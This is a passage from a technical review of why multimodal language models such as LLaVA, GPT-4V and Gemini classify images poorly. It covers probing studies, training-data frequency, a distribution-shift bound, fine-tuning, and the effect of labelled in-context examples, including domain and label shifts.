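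Choosing the most probable label, instead of letting LLaVA write freely, also helped. The second row of the table includes a correction for names that the model finds likely whatever the image shows. For an image *x*, a prompt *q* and a label *c*, the score is

$$s(c)=t\,P(c\mid x,q)+(1-t)\,P(c\mid q)$$

With *t* above 1, this subtracts part of the probability that the label has without the image. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.35 with the image and 0.30 without it, while "bobcat" has 0.30 with the image and 0.05 without it. At *t* = 2, "cat" scores 0.40 and "bobcat" scores 0.55, so "bobcat" ranks higher.

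The correction raised LLaVA's accuracy on cars from 0.0% to 48.8%. LLaVA could therefore tell many car models apart but did not write their exact names. On ImageNet, even with the correction, LLaVA scored 27 points below zero-shot CLIP, which reached 74.8%.

The probes show that most of the loss occurs in the final step, when the model turns its features into words. On ImageNet, the probe's accuracy falls by only 8 points, from 85.2% on CLIP's features to 77.1% on those from LLaVA's last layer. LLaVA's best accuracy when answering in words is 30 points below that of the last-layer probe.

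The model chooses its first word using the last layer's features at the end of the prompt, and a probe on those features alone scored 76.9%. The probe and the model's output layer are both linear classifiers on nearly the same numbers, but the probe was trained on labelled images to recognise the 1,000 classes, whereas the output layer has to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

Having to answer in text does not by itself cause the failure. When the researchers trained LLaVA to write the class name, changing only the small projector between the encoder and the language model, it did about as well as the probe on CLIP (last row of the table). *DepthLM* reports a similar result for estimating distances in a picture, where an MLLM trained with ordinary text answers was as accurate as specialist vision models.

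### Is the problem limited to names?

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tests six tasks that require looking at pictures but no names or expert knowledge, such as finding the same point in two photographs. For five of them, it reads the answer from the encoder without any training, for example by picking the point with the most similar features. This largely avoids the objection that a probe, because it learns from labels, could acquire knowledge that the MLLM never had.

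The encoders did much better alone than inside an MLLM. CLIP matched paintings by style with 76.1% accuracy, but an MLLM built on the same frozen CLIP encoder scored 53.8%, where guessing gives 50%. For judging which of two objects is nearer, the scores were 85.2% and 62.3%. (This is the one task for which the encoder needed additional training.)

The MLLM scored 61.8% on the same distance questions when it received a blank picture, so the real picture added almost nothing to its score. Its choices also followed a similar pattern with and without the picture, which suggests that it mostly relied on the language model's biases.

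These MLLMs only had to answer with a letter, so a missing link between features and category names cannot fully explain their failures. The language model seems to make poor use of visual information more generally. Fu and colleagues also found that the features remained useful through most of the MLLM's layers, which agrees with the probing results of Zhang, Unell and colleagues.

The two studies differ on which part to retrain. Zhang, Unell and colleagues needed to retrain only the projector, but according to the project page of *Hidden in plain sight*, retraining the language model helped most. This may be because the tasks were different. Naming a flower means connecting its features with a word the model has already learned, which a better projector can do. But to match points in two pictures, the language model has to compare features with each other, which it may not have learned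 to do.

Other studies support the view that MLLMs leave visual information unused. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired questions with unrelated pictures and probed the projector's output in 13 models. The probes identified the picture's category 74% to 79% of the time. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, masked the input to highlight the relevant parts of the picture, which raised the accuracy of several MLLM families without any training.

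The language model loses information, but it can also compensate for weaker visual features. When *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disabled parts of the processing in three CLIP-based MLLMs so that the visual features carried less context, the language model could largely make up for the loss.

### Medical images are a harder case

The studies of ordinary photographs agree that the features are mostly good enough. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reach a more mixed conclusion for medicine in *Lost in the Hype*. They probed every layer of 14 open medical MLLMs on breast ultrasound images, CT scans for COVID-19 and children's chest X-rays. The leading medical MLLMs struggled to match the average performance of 23 conventional networks.

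Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to weak features from the encoder, information lost in the projector, poor processing in the language model, and a mismatch between the language model's final features and the text it generates. The first cause contradicts the claim that visual features are unlikely to be the bottleneck. On the chest X-rays, the probes sometimes became less accurate from one encoder layer to the next, so the encoder was discarding useful information before the language model received it.

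The projector seems to matter least. Zhu and colleagues list it as a source of failure, but they report that probe accuracy usually changed very little at that stage.

In some cases, accuracy dropped sharply at the language model's first layer and then recovered. In others, it stayed level or declined gradually.

The final answers were often less accurate than the last probe, as with LLaVA on photographs, but occasionally more accurate. A probe can therefore miss information that the model can use, perhaps because the probe learned from only a few hundred images, so a low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one.

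*MedProb* (2026) found more encouraging results for medical questions about images. Linear probes on the internal features of Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision averaged about 81% accuracy across three collections. A nonlinear probe did no better, so the relevant information could already be read out linearly. But these features probably reflect the question as well as the image, so the 81% does not measure how well the encoder separates diseases.

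Poor features and a failure to connect those features to the labels could both contribute to an MLLM's errors on a dataset such as HAM10000. Separating their effects would require probes on the same MLLM, images and label list.

### How often the model has met the class

Zhang, Unell and colleagues argue that LLaVA fails to turn its features into the right words because it had too few training examples that connect the two. LLaVA's own training data, unlike its encoder's, are public, so the researchers could count how often each ImageNet class name appears in them. LLaVA was right on 82.7% of images from classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times, but only 3.0% from classes whose names appeared fewer than 10 times.

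The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the classes were in the same order on both measures. It was 0.69 on Caltech101 and 0.40 on Flowers102.

Differences in visual difficulty between rare and common classes do not explain the pattern, because CLIP's accuracy on the same ImageNet classes had almost no correlation with their frequency in LLaVA's data (−0.13).

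Part of the correlation may also reflect which words LLaVA tends to write, an explanation that is harder to exclude. LLaVA answered in free text, and an answer counted only if it contained the correct name. A model that writes "dog" for a picture of a rare breed is marked wrong even if it could have picked the breed from a list. A language model is also more likely to write common names, whatever images it has seen.

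The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence because it tested the effect of changing the training data. After LLaVA was fine-tuned on ImageNet, where the classes are about equally frequent, the correlation disappeared (−0.02).

Qu and Xie found that both CLIP and LLaVA do worse on unusual pairings of objects. LLaVA was more accurate when the concepts in a question and its answer often occurred together in CLIP's training captions. The correlation was 0.70 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, and 0.62 on VQAv2, which asks general questions about photographs. LLaVA also tended to answer "Yes" when a question mentioned concepts that often occur together, whether or not that was correct.

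### Can theory predict the loss?

If unfamiliar data cause the errors, it might be possible to predict a model's loss from how unfamiliar the data are. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the loss from this unfamiliarity. It treats the data from the last stage of training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, as in distribution.

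The theory uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let *P* be the familiar data and *Q* the new data, with inputs *X* and correct answers *Y*. The "effective mutual information" (EMI) of a model θ is the information that its answers share with the inputs, minus the information that the correct answers share with them:

$$\mathrm{EMI}(P)=I(P_X\otimes P_\theta)-I(P_{XY})$$

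The second term makes datasets comparable, because some kinds of question allow more informative answers than others. In the simpler of two theorems, the drop in EMI from familiar to new data has this limit:

$$\mathrm{EMI}(P)-\mathrm{EMI}(Q)\le \hat H\left(\sqrt{D(P_v,Q_v)}+\sqrt{D(P_t,Q_t)}\right)+8\,(\delta_P+\delta_Q)^{1/4}$$

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The subscripts *v* and *t* stand for the images and the prompt text. *Ĥ* is the largest combined uncertainty of the correct answer and the model's answer for any input. δ<sub>*P*</sub> and δ<sub>*Q*</sub> limit how far the overall mix of the model's answers may differ from the mix of correct ones.

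The possible loss grows as the images or the prompts become less like the training data, and as the mix of answers becomes less like the correct mix. The theorem assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same, as in covariate shift. The more general version drops this assumption and adds terms for changes in the right answers and in how images and prompts are paired.

Oh and colleagues compared the estimated drop with the estimated limit for four LLaVA models under 61 shifts, including blur, frost, typing errors, harder photographs and translated questions. The correlation was 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones, so the formula roughly indicates which shifts are worse. The tests used open-ended questions and did not include image classification.

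For classification, the limit is too loose to be of much use. Suppose a model is perfect on familiar images but guesses on new ones with seven equally common classes. Its EMI drops by ln 7, or about 1.9. If δ<sub>*P*</sub> and δ<sub>*Q*</sub> add up to only 0.01, the last term of the formula is already

$$8\times0.01^{1/4}\approx2.5.$$

The formula therefore could not rule out that the model is guessing, even if the new images had the same distribution as the old ones.

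EMI also does not measure whether answers are right. A model that calls every tumour "normal" and all normal tissue "tumour" has an accuracy of 0%, but it has the same EMI as a perfect model because its answers contain as much information about the images. This is a serious limitation here, since the failure in question is a wrong link between features and labels. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI is close to a measure of answer quality, but only for models whose answers already approximate the correct ones.

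### Does fine-tuning solve the problem?

Fine-tuning works very well on the classes it covers, even when the examples aren't written as a classification task. Zhang, Unell and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on captions that mention the class name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass". Accuracy was 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars, about 5 points lower than with plain labels.

The researchers then tested whether better recognition helps with other questions. For ImageWikiQA, they had GPT-4 write 2,000 multiple-choice questions about objects in ImageNet pictures. A typical question asks where the animal in the picture is native to, without naming the animal. Random guessing would score 25%.

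| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | ImageWikiQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without further training | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet only | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet and LLaVA's original data | 49.8 |
| Without further training, but told the correct class | 55.9 |

Training on both sets of data raised accuracy by 11.8 points. The original model scored 17.9 points higher when the prompt named the object, so the training produced about two thirds of the gain that perfect recognition would have. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's.

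Training on ImageNet alone instead lowered LLaVA's score on ImageWikiQA by 7.4 points, even though the model had just learned to recognise the objects in the pictures. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns a new one. This is a reason to mix in some of an MLLM's earlier training data when fine-tuning it for one field.

In these experiments, the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. The results therefore show that fine-tuning can teach an MLLM new classes, but not that it will then recognise those classes in pictures from another hospital or camera location.

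Most of the evidence on that question comes from CLIP. Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of unrelated objects into ImageNet photographs. CLIP was 10 percentage points less accurate on the most unusual pairings than on the most common ones. Fine-tuning on such edited pictures reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited pictures. But on computer-generated scenes with unusual pairings, it helped little more than fine-tuning on unedited photographs, so the model had adapted to one kind of image without learning to handle unusual combinations in general.

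Results from other fields are similar. An adapter trained on other camera-trap pictures made CLIP 12 points worse on Terra Incognita. Training on satellite data improved EarthDial's recognition of scenes, but it did worse than general-purpose models on objects. Zhu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on chest X-rays can damage a medical MLLM's image encoder, because the probes on its layers changed shape and lost accuracy with depth. Fine-tuning therefore works well when the labelled images come from the place where the model will be used, but is unreliable when they come from elsewhere.

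## How much do labelled examples in the prompt help?

Labelled examples can raise an MLLM's accuracy by tens of percentage points when they come from the same source as the test images. In the largest test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gained 17 points on average with the best number of examples. Open models have improved less reliably. A simple classifier that uses the same labelled images often does about as well as the MLLM.

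### What the prompt contains

In Jiang and colleagues' prompts, each example consists of an image, the question "What is in the image above?", the list of permitted labels, and the correct answer. The test image comes last, with the same question and list, and the model fills in the answer and a confidence score. For HAM10000, the prompt might contain seven close-ups of skin lesions, one for each class, followed by the lesion the model has to classify.

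Some papers count the examples per class, and others count the total. In *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues, 2024), "ten-shot" means ten images of each class, so a prompt for two classes contains 20 examples. The numbers below are totals unless marked as per class.

### Two to eight examples

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini with up to eight examples from the same distribution as the test images. They first reduced each dataset to two groups with equal numbers of images per class, so guessing should be right about half the time. These scores are therefore not comparable with the zero-shot results in earlier sections. For instance, GPT-4 without examples scored 9.8% on NIH-Chest when choosing among 20 labels and 63.4% on the reduced task.

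The table gives accuracy in percent with zero, two, four and eight examples.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| XCOVFour (X-ray) | 45.3 → 68.8 → 83.1 → 84.3 | 74.2 → 87.0 → 84.2 → 79.8 |
| CT-XCOV (CT) | 50.0 → 47.1 → 65.8 → 59.1 | 54.3 → 57.1 → 61.5 → 81.3 |
| NIH-Chest (X-ray) | 63.4 → 63.4 → 72.0 → 73.6 | 58.5 → 62.6 → 66.3 → 69.3 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 54.4 → 64.5 → 66.7 → 64.0 | 53.3 → 70.8 → 65.6 → 75.6 |
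| iWildCam (camera trap) | 64.2 → 72.8 → 89.0 → 92.7 | 97.5 → 96.7 → 97.8 → 97.8 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 50.0 → 50.0 → 56.8 → 45.2 | 53.2 → 50.5 → 58.5 → 50.4 |
| DrugOOD, split by assay | 44.7 → 45.4 → 50.0 → 39.5 | 48.8 → 46.5 → 43.8 → 46.5 |

GPT-4 and Gemini both improved on X-rays, CT scans and skin lesions when given labelled examples. GPT-4 also improved greatly on camera-trap pictures, where Gemini was already close to 100%. But more examples did not always help. On XCOVFour, Gemini scored highest with two examples, and its score was 7 points lower with eight.

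On Camelyon17, both models did a little better with four examples but lost the gain with eight. On the three versions of the molecule task, eight examples changed accuracy by between −5 and +7 points. This is unsurprising because a handful of drawings cannot teach a model which molecules act on an unnamed target.

Labelled examples could supply the link between visual features and label names that Zhang and colleagues believe the models lack, but they also show the model what the labels mean. On CT-XCOV, Gemini gained 27 points from eight examples, while an older version had gained about 20 points on the full dataset from the expert prompt alone. Examples can therefore help by clarifying the question as well as by supplying the missing link.

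### Up to 2,000 examples

Jiang and colleagues used far longer prompts, with up to almost 2,000 examples. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 datasets: ten for classification, two for answering questions about images, and two for locating objects. For the tasks with one label per image, both the examples and the test images included equal numbers from each class.

The following table gives accuracy in percent without examples and with the number of examples that worked best. For CheXpert, it gives macro F1.

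| Dataset | Classes | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, best | Gemini, none | Gemini, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 10 | 55.4 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 74.2 |
| UC Merced (aerial) | 21 | 91.0 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 98.6 |
| Terra Incognita (camera trap) | 9 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 66.7 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 7 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| FIVES (eye) | 4 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| CheXpert (X-ray) | 5 | 28.5 | 42.5 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
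| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 2 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 35 | 83.1 | 94.1 | 85.3 | 97.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 39.3 | 74.5 | 69.9 | 83.2 |
| DrugOOD (molecules) | 2 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

Gemini's largest gain, 38 points, was on EuroSAT. Most of that gain required more than one example per class, since its best score was 31 points higher than its score with ten examples, one per class. On FIVES, where it had been guessing, its best score was 27 points higher than its score with 20 examples.

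GPT-4o gained 30 points on Terra Incognita with labelled examples, but this only brought it up to Gemini's score without any. GPT-4o's own score without examples, 29.3%, was unusually low. The older GPT-4V had scored 45.9% in the study by Han and colleagues, on other pictures from the same collection and with one more class. Part of GPT-4o's gain may therefore be due to its low starting score. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, improved substantially on only four of the ten classification datasets.

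The gains on Camelyon17 seem to contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found no reliable improvement. The number of examples probably explains the difference. Ferber and colleagues tested GPT-4V on PatchCamelyon, a similar collection of lymph-node patches. It scored 60.0% without examples and 61.7% with three random examples per class, but 75.0% with ten per class. These scores are imprecise because the test used only 60 patches. Still, eight examples in total may be too few for this task.

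In their tests, GPT-4V without examples recognised every tumour patch on PatchCamelyon but also called 80% of the normal patches tumours. With ten examples per class, chosen for their similarity to the test patch, it classified 80% of the normal patches correctly and still found nearly all the tumours. The model was evidently biased towards answering "tumour", and having normal tissue for comparison largely corrected this.

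### How quickly does accuracy rise?

Gemini's accuracy often rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples increased tenfold. Jiang and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of examples *N*, and required it to pass through the score without examples, *a*<sub>0</sub>. If the model scores *a<sub>i</sub>* with *N<sub>i</sub>* examples, the slope *b* of the best-fitting line is

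$$b=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,(a_i-a_0)}{\sum_i x_i^2},\qquad x_i=\log_{10}(N_i+1)$$

Adding 1 to *N* makes *x* zero when there are no examples. The slope, which Jiang and colleagues call data efficiency, is roughly the number of points gained by using ten times as many examples.

Gemini's slope on HAM10000 was 6.94, and its accuracy without examples was 33.3%. The line therefore predicts

$$33.3+6.94\times\log_{10}(7+1)\approx 39.6$$

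percent with seven examples, which is close to the measured 40%. It predicts 47.2% with 99 examples and 54.2% with 999.

The slopes of different datasets may not be comparable, though, because *N* seems to be defined differently. If *N* is the total number of examples, Gemini's published slope of 20.61 on EuroSAT implies an accuracy of 98% with 1,000 examples, but its best score was 74.2%. The slope fits much better if *N* is the number of examples per class. The line then predicts 42.4% with one per class and 77.5% with 100, close to the measured scores of about 43% and 74%. The slope on HAM10000, however, fits the total number of examples.

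A straight line also fits GPT-4o's results poorly. On many datasets, its accuracy fell sharply with the first examples and then rose above the starting point. On Oxford Pets, it gained 11 points with the best number of examples, yet the line's slope was −3.72. Someone who tried only a few examples with GPT-4o might wrongly conclude that examples do not help.

The best scores in the table are slightly too high, because Jiang and colleagues chose the best number of examples after seeing the test results. DrugOOD shows how much this can matter. If a model guesses on 200 test images with two balanced classes, its accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points. Over eight tests with different numbers of examples, its best score will average about 55%. GPT-4o's best score was 55.0% and Gemini's was 55.5%, so these gains are not evidence that the examples taught the models anything about molecules.

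Chance cannot explain the 38-point gain on EuroSAT, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 12- and 13-point gains on Camelyon17, where the test used only 100 images. Choosing the number of examples on one set of labelled images and measuring accuracy on another would avoid this problem.

### Why does asking about many images at once help?

Long prompts are expensive, so Jiang and colleagues put up to 50 test images in each one. For Gemini on Terra Incognita with 810 examples, this lowered the cost per test image from $1.84 to $0.04 at 2024 prices, and the time from 34.9 to 1.7 seconds.

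Batching also raised Gemini's accuracy without labelled examples. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues asked it about one image at a time, with 49 other images in the prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a prompt with only the test image.

| Added to the prompt | Terra Incognita | UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| 49 images of one class, without labels | +3.0 | −2.6 |
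| 49 images of all classes, without labels | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| 49 images of all classes, with Gemini's own predicted labels | +12.0 | +7.2 |

The first row suggests that just seeing more camera-trap pictures helps a little, perhaps because the model adapts to their appearance. Seeing all the classes helps more, since the model can compare the animals or places. Adding the labels Gemini had predicted for the other images had the largest effect. These labels were often wrong on Terra Incognita, but they still acted as rough examples.

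The same thing can happen within an ordinary batch, because the model writes its answers one after another and its answer for the tenth image can depend on the first nine. With all three additions, accuracy was about the same as in a real batch of 50, so together they explain most of the benefit.

A user with many images to classify can therefore get some of the benefit of labelled examples by batching the images, without labelling any. But Gemini did best on CheXpert and EuroSAT when it received one test image at a time.

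### Do open models benefit?

The open models that Jiang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from examples. A year later, *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) reported a similar result for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which usually did best without examples and did not become more accurate when more were added.

Labelled examples often help larger and newer open models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested five such models on images that partly contradict the patterns models learn in training, such as a peacock with three legs. The models had to count legs, name colours and shapes, and identify directions and positions. With 16 examples, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 86.6% for Gemma 4 (31B), from 69.9% to 79.6% for Qwen3-VL (32B), and from 44.1%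 to 74.5% for Qwen3.5 (27B). InternVL3.5 gained 18 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL gained 16.

Labelled examples helped mostly on the unexpected images. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, they raised accuracy by 27.2 points on these images and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The examples seem to have made the model count the legs it could see and rely less on the usual number for a bird. If they had only taught it how to format its answers, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image.

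With labelled examples in the counting task, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on normal ones, probably because it counts less reliably than it remembers. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less overall. Shuffling the labels of their examples made little difference, so they barely used the information in the labels.

*In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that examples also help with medical photographs. The paper tested eleven open models that can run on a laptop, using prompts that contained labelled photographs similar to the test image. Most of the improvement came from the first eight to ten photographs. Qwen3.5 (27B) did best, with an accuracy of 87.2% on a collection with ten kinds of wound and 67.8% on another with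 nine. The second score is uncertain by about 10 points either way because it comes from only 90 images.

Examples can still harm the same family of models on another task. *QCalEval* (2026) tests whether models understand calibration plots from quantum computers. All seven closed models improved with examples, and so did Gemma 4 (31B), which rose from 62.1 to 86.0 on one type of question. On the same questions, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost 18.4 points and a 35-billion-parameter version lost 16.7. The Qwen3.5 models did best with one example and got worse as more were added.

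Whether labelled examples help an open model therefore depends on the task. With examples, Qwen3.5 became much better at naming colours and kinds of wound but worse at interpreting scientific plots, possibly because it had to keep the many small details of a plot separate from those in the example plots. *UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect of examples as highly dependent on the task, in models that both interpret and generate images. Users of an open model should compare its accuracy with and without examples on their own images.

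### Do the models use the example images or only the labels?

Each example contains an image and text, and a model might learn only from the text. The text shows which labels are possible, how common they are, and how to write the answer. Researchers can test this by removing the images from the examples and keeping the text.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, tested open models using examples with and without their images. On the general questions of VQAv2, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with four examples without their images, and 79.1% with four complete examples. The example images thus added only 0.4 percentage points. But Qwen2-VL could already answer most of these questions from the test image alone, so it had little to learn from the examples.

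Chen and colleagues therefore built a dataset, TrueMICL, in which the answer depends on the example images. In one task, the model must classify characters using a link between images and labels that it can learn only from the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent with four examples.

| Model | No examples | Text of the examples only | Complete examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 23.0 | 24.3 | 83.3 |
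| Phi-3.5-Vision | 21.3 | 28.3 | 68.0 |
| Idefics3 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 67.7 |

All three models clearly used the images here. They did much worse on another task, in which they had to work out from the examples how to combine the numbers on a clock face, for example by multiplying them. Qwen2-VL scored 27.7% with text alone and 31.0% with text and images.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models give the images too little attention, the weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the output. In one model, image tokens received only 28% of the attention. Training a few extra parameters to favour the images increased this share to 46.7%. With this method, Qwen2-VL's average accuracy on TrueMICL rose from 77.7% to 83.0%. The models therefore use the example images, but less than they could.

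*What Makes Multimodal In Context Learning Work* (2024) comes to a similar conclusion for older models, which relied mainly on the text of the examples, though less so in classification than in other tasks. When the examples were similar to the test image, the models tended to copy the answer of the last one. They did no better than a program that chose the most common answer among the examples.

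A model can score well by copying labels from the prompt. If the prompt contains the labelled images that look most like the test image, their labels are often correct for the test image too. High accuracy is then partly due to the program that selected the examples.

### Would a simple classifier do as well?

Labelled images can also be used to train a linear probe or to build a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the labels of the most similar images. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their long prompts with either method, so their gains do not show that putting 1,000 labelled images in an MLLM's prompt is the best way to use them.

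Ferber and colleagues compared GPT-4V with linear classifiers that used features from four networks trained on ImageNet. For each test image, they trained new classifiers on exactly the images in GPT-4V's prompt. With ten examples per class, GPT-4V scored 88.3% on PatchCamelyon, 6.6 points above the best classifier. On MHIST, a set of bowel polyp images, it scored 83.3%, 3.3 points above the best classifier.

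These leads amount to four and two images out of 60, so they could be due to chance. The classifiers GPT-4V was compared with were also fairly weak. Ferber and colleagues trained each one for ten passes over as few as 20 images, which may not have been enough for it to make full use of the features. The results show that GPT-4V can match a basic classifier given the same examples, but not that it is better than a well-trained one.

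Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, provide a broader comparison. They gave CLIP and five open MLLMs access to the same labelled images from ten datasets, including flowers, cars, textures and satellite scenes. For CLIP, they used nearest neighbours and a method called Tip-Adapter, which adds the similarity to the labelled images of a class to the usual score for its name:

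$$\text{score}(c)=\cos(v,t_c)+\omega\sum_{i\in E_c}\cos(v,v_i)$$

Here *E<sub>c</sub>* contains the labelled images of class *c*, *v<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of one of them, and ω is the weight given to these images. The labelled images would not all fit into an MLLM's prompt, so each prompt contained only the 4, 8 or 16 most similar to the test image according to CLIP ViT-B/32. Most of the models did far worse with random examples than with none.

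The table gives average accuracy in percent. Each column heading is the number of labelled images available per class, which is also the total number of examples in each MLLM prompt.

| Method | None | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Tip-Adapter | 72.9 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, nearest neighbours | – | 67.2 | 73.1 | 76.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, nearest neighbours | – | 54.2 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
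| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 61.3 | 68.1 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 61.2 | 61.3 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 38.5 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 67.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 55.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 39.6 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 53.0 |

With 16 labelled examples, Qwen2-VL nearly matched the best CLIP method. It scored 14 points higher than a vote by the small CLIP model that selected its examples, so it did more than count their labels. LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-4-Multimodal did worse than that vote.

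Garosi and colleagues describe the MLLMs as twice as efficient at learning from examples because their relative improvement was about twice CLIP's. But the MLLMs started from lower scores, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage. The examples also leave the MLLM with fewer plausible names to choose from. This may explain much of Qwen2-VL's improvement on 196 car models, where its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 83.1% when the prompt contained 16 similar cars with their names.

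The comparison is less favourable to MLLMs on satellite images. In *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 82.3% on EuroSAT, using nearest neighbours and 160 labelled images. The best of the five MLLMs, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 73.7%, and Qwen2-VL scored 53.8%. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 84.2% and Gemini 74.2%, each with its best number of examples. The two studies used different test images, but CLIP can evidently do well on EuroSAT without a language model once it has some labelled images.

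Martvel and colleagues found that the larger MLLMs classified wound images better than a nearest-neighbour vote over the same examples, even when the vote gave more weight to more similar images. However, the vote used CLIP ViT-B/32 features. A stronger encoder might have closed the gap, since the results of Garosi and colleagues show that a larger CLIP model can be much better.

Pathology already has a specialist encoder, Phikon, which was trained on microscope images of cancer. Ferber and colleagues used it to choose the most useful examples for GPT-4V's prompts. On MHIST, nearest-neighbour classification with Phikon's features scored 10 points higher than GPT-4V with ten examples per class. The nearest-neighbour method used the whole labelled training set, while each GPT-4V prompt contained only 20 images from it. But Ferber and colleagues had to search the same labelled set to choose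 those 20, so using GPT-4V did not reduce the amount of labelling needed.

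## What happens when the examples differ from the test images?

Labelled examples from another hospital or camera can help an MLLM almost as much as examples from the same source as the test images. They help much less when they suggest a misleading pattern, for instance when every picture of one animal comes from the same camera. In one study, a single example lowered accuracy on all four medical datasets tested. Most of the direct evidence comes from GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, both from 2023.

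### Examples from another domain

Zhang and colleagues tested domain, label and spurious correlation shifts separately. For domain shift, they picked two domains from each dataset and took the examples from one and the test images from the other. The table gives the gains they published in 2024, in percentage points over the accuracy without examples. The gains from matched examples differ from those in the 2025 version because the 2024 version used older models.

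| Model | Dataset | Examples | Gain, same domain | Gain, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | iWildCam (camera trap) | 2 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4V | iWildCam | 8 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4V | HAM10000 (skin) | 8 | 20.3 | 13.9 |
| Gemini | HAM10000 | 8 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Gemini | CT-XCOV (CT) | 2 | −1.0 | 24.5 |
| Gemini | CT-XCOV | 4 | 29.2 | 27.5 |

With eight examples, GPT-4V gained 6 to 8 points less when the examples came from a different domain than the test images, while Gemini gained just as much as it did with examples from the same domain. A mismatch should not help in itself, so its advantage with two examples on CT-XCOV probably came from the particular examples used.

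The shifts may also have been mild. The description of CT-XCOV names no hospitals or other domains, and some domains of HAM10000 are only ways of confirming a diagnosis. The 2025 abstract still lists domain shifts as a weakness of in-context examples, but the paper's listed contributions include the finding that these shifts do not significantly hinder the models. The figures support that finding, at least for these datasets.

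Han and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind. They gave GPT-4V one labelled example from each of two classes, both from the same domain, and asked it to classify an image from another domain. In one prompt, they showed it a normal patch and a tumour patch from one hospital, followed by a patch from a different hospital, and asked, "What is the third image?" Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on Camelyon17, 8.4 on a pneumonia dataset, 2.4 on DrugOOD and 16.7 on NIH-Chest.

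The smaller gains could be due to chance, especially the gain on DrugOOD's molecule drawings. Han and colleagues describe the examples both as "representative" and as randomly selected. If somebody picked typical cases by hand, random examples might help less. The test shows that examples from another domain can help, but not how much the shift reduces their benefit, because it has no comparison with examples from the same domain.

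In one published case, GPT-4V's confidence scores did not distinguish its wrong answer from its correct one. It first called a healthy chest X-ray "Pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.85. After seeing the two examples, it answered "Normal", again with a confidence of 0.85.

### Unbalanced labels

To test label shift, Zhang and colleagues took the examples and the test images from the same domain but divided eight examples unevenly between two classes. They kept the test images the same. The table gives accuracy in percent. The 2025 version labels the models "GPT-4" and "Gemini", but the scores are identical to those in the 2024 version, so they come from GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision.

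| Model | Dataset | 1:7 | 2:6 | 4:4 | 6:2 | 7:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | XCOVFour (X-ray) | 90.8 | 82.0 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4V | NIH-Chest (X-ray) | 71.9 | 70.7 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4V | CT-XCOV (CT) | 44.5 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 48.6 |
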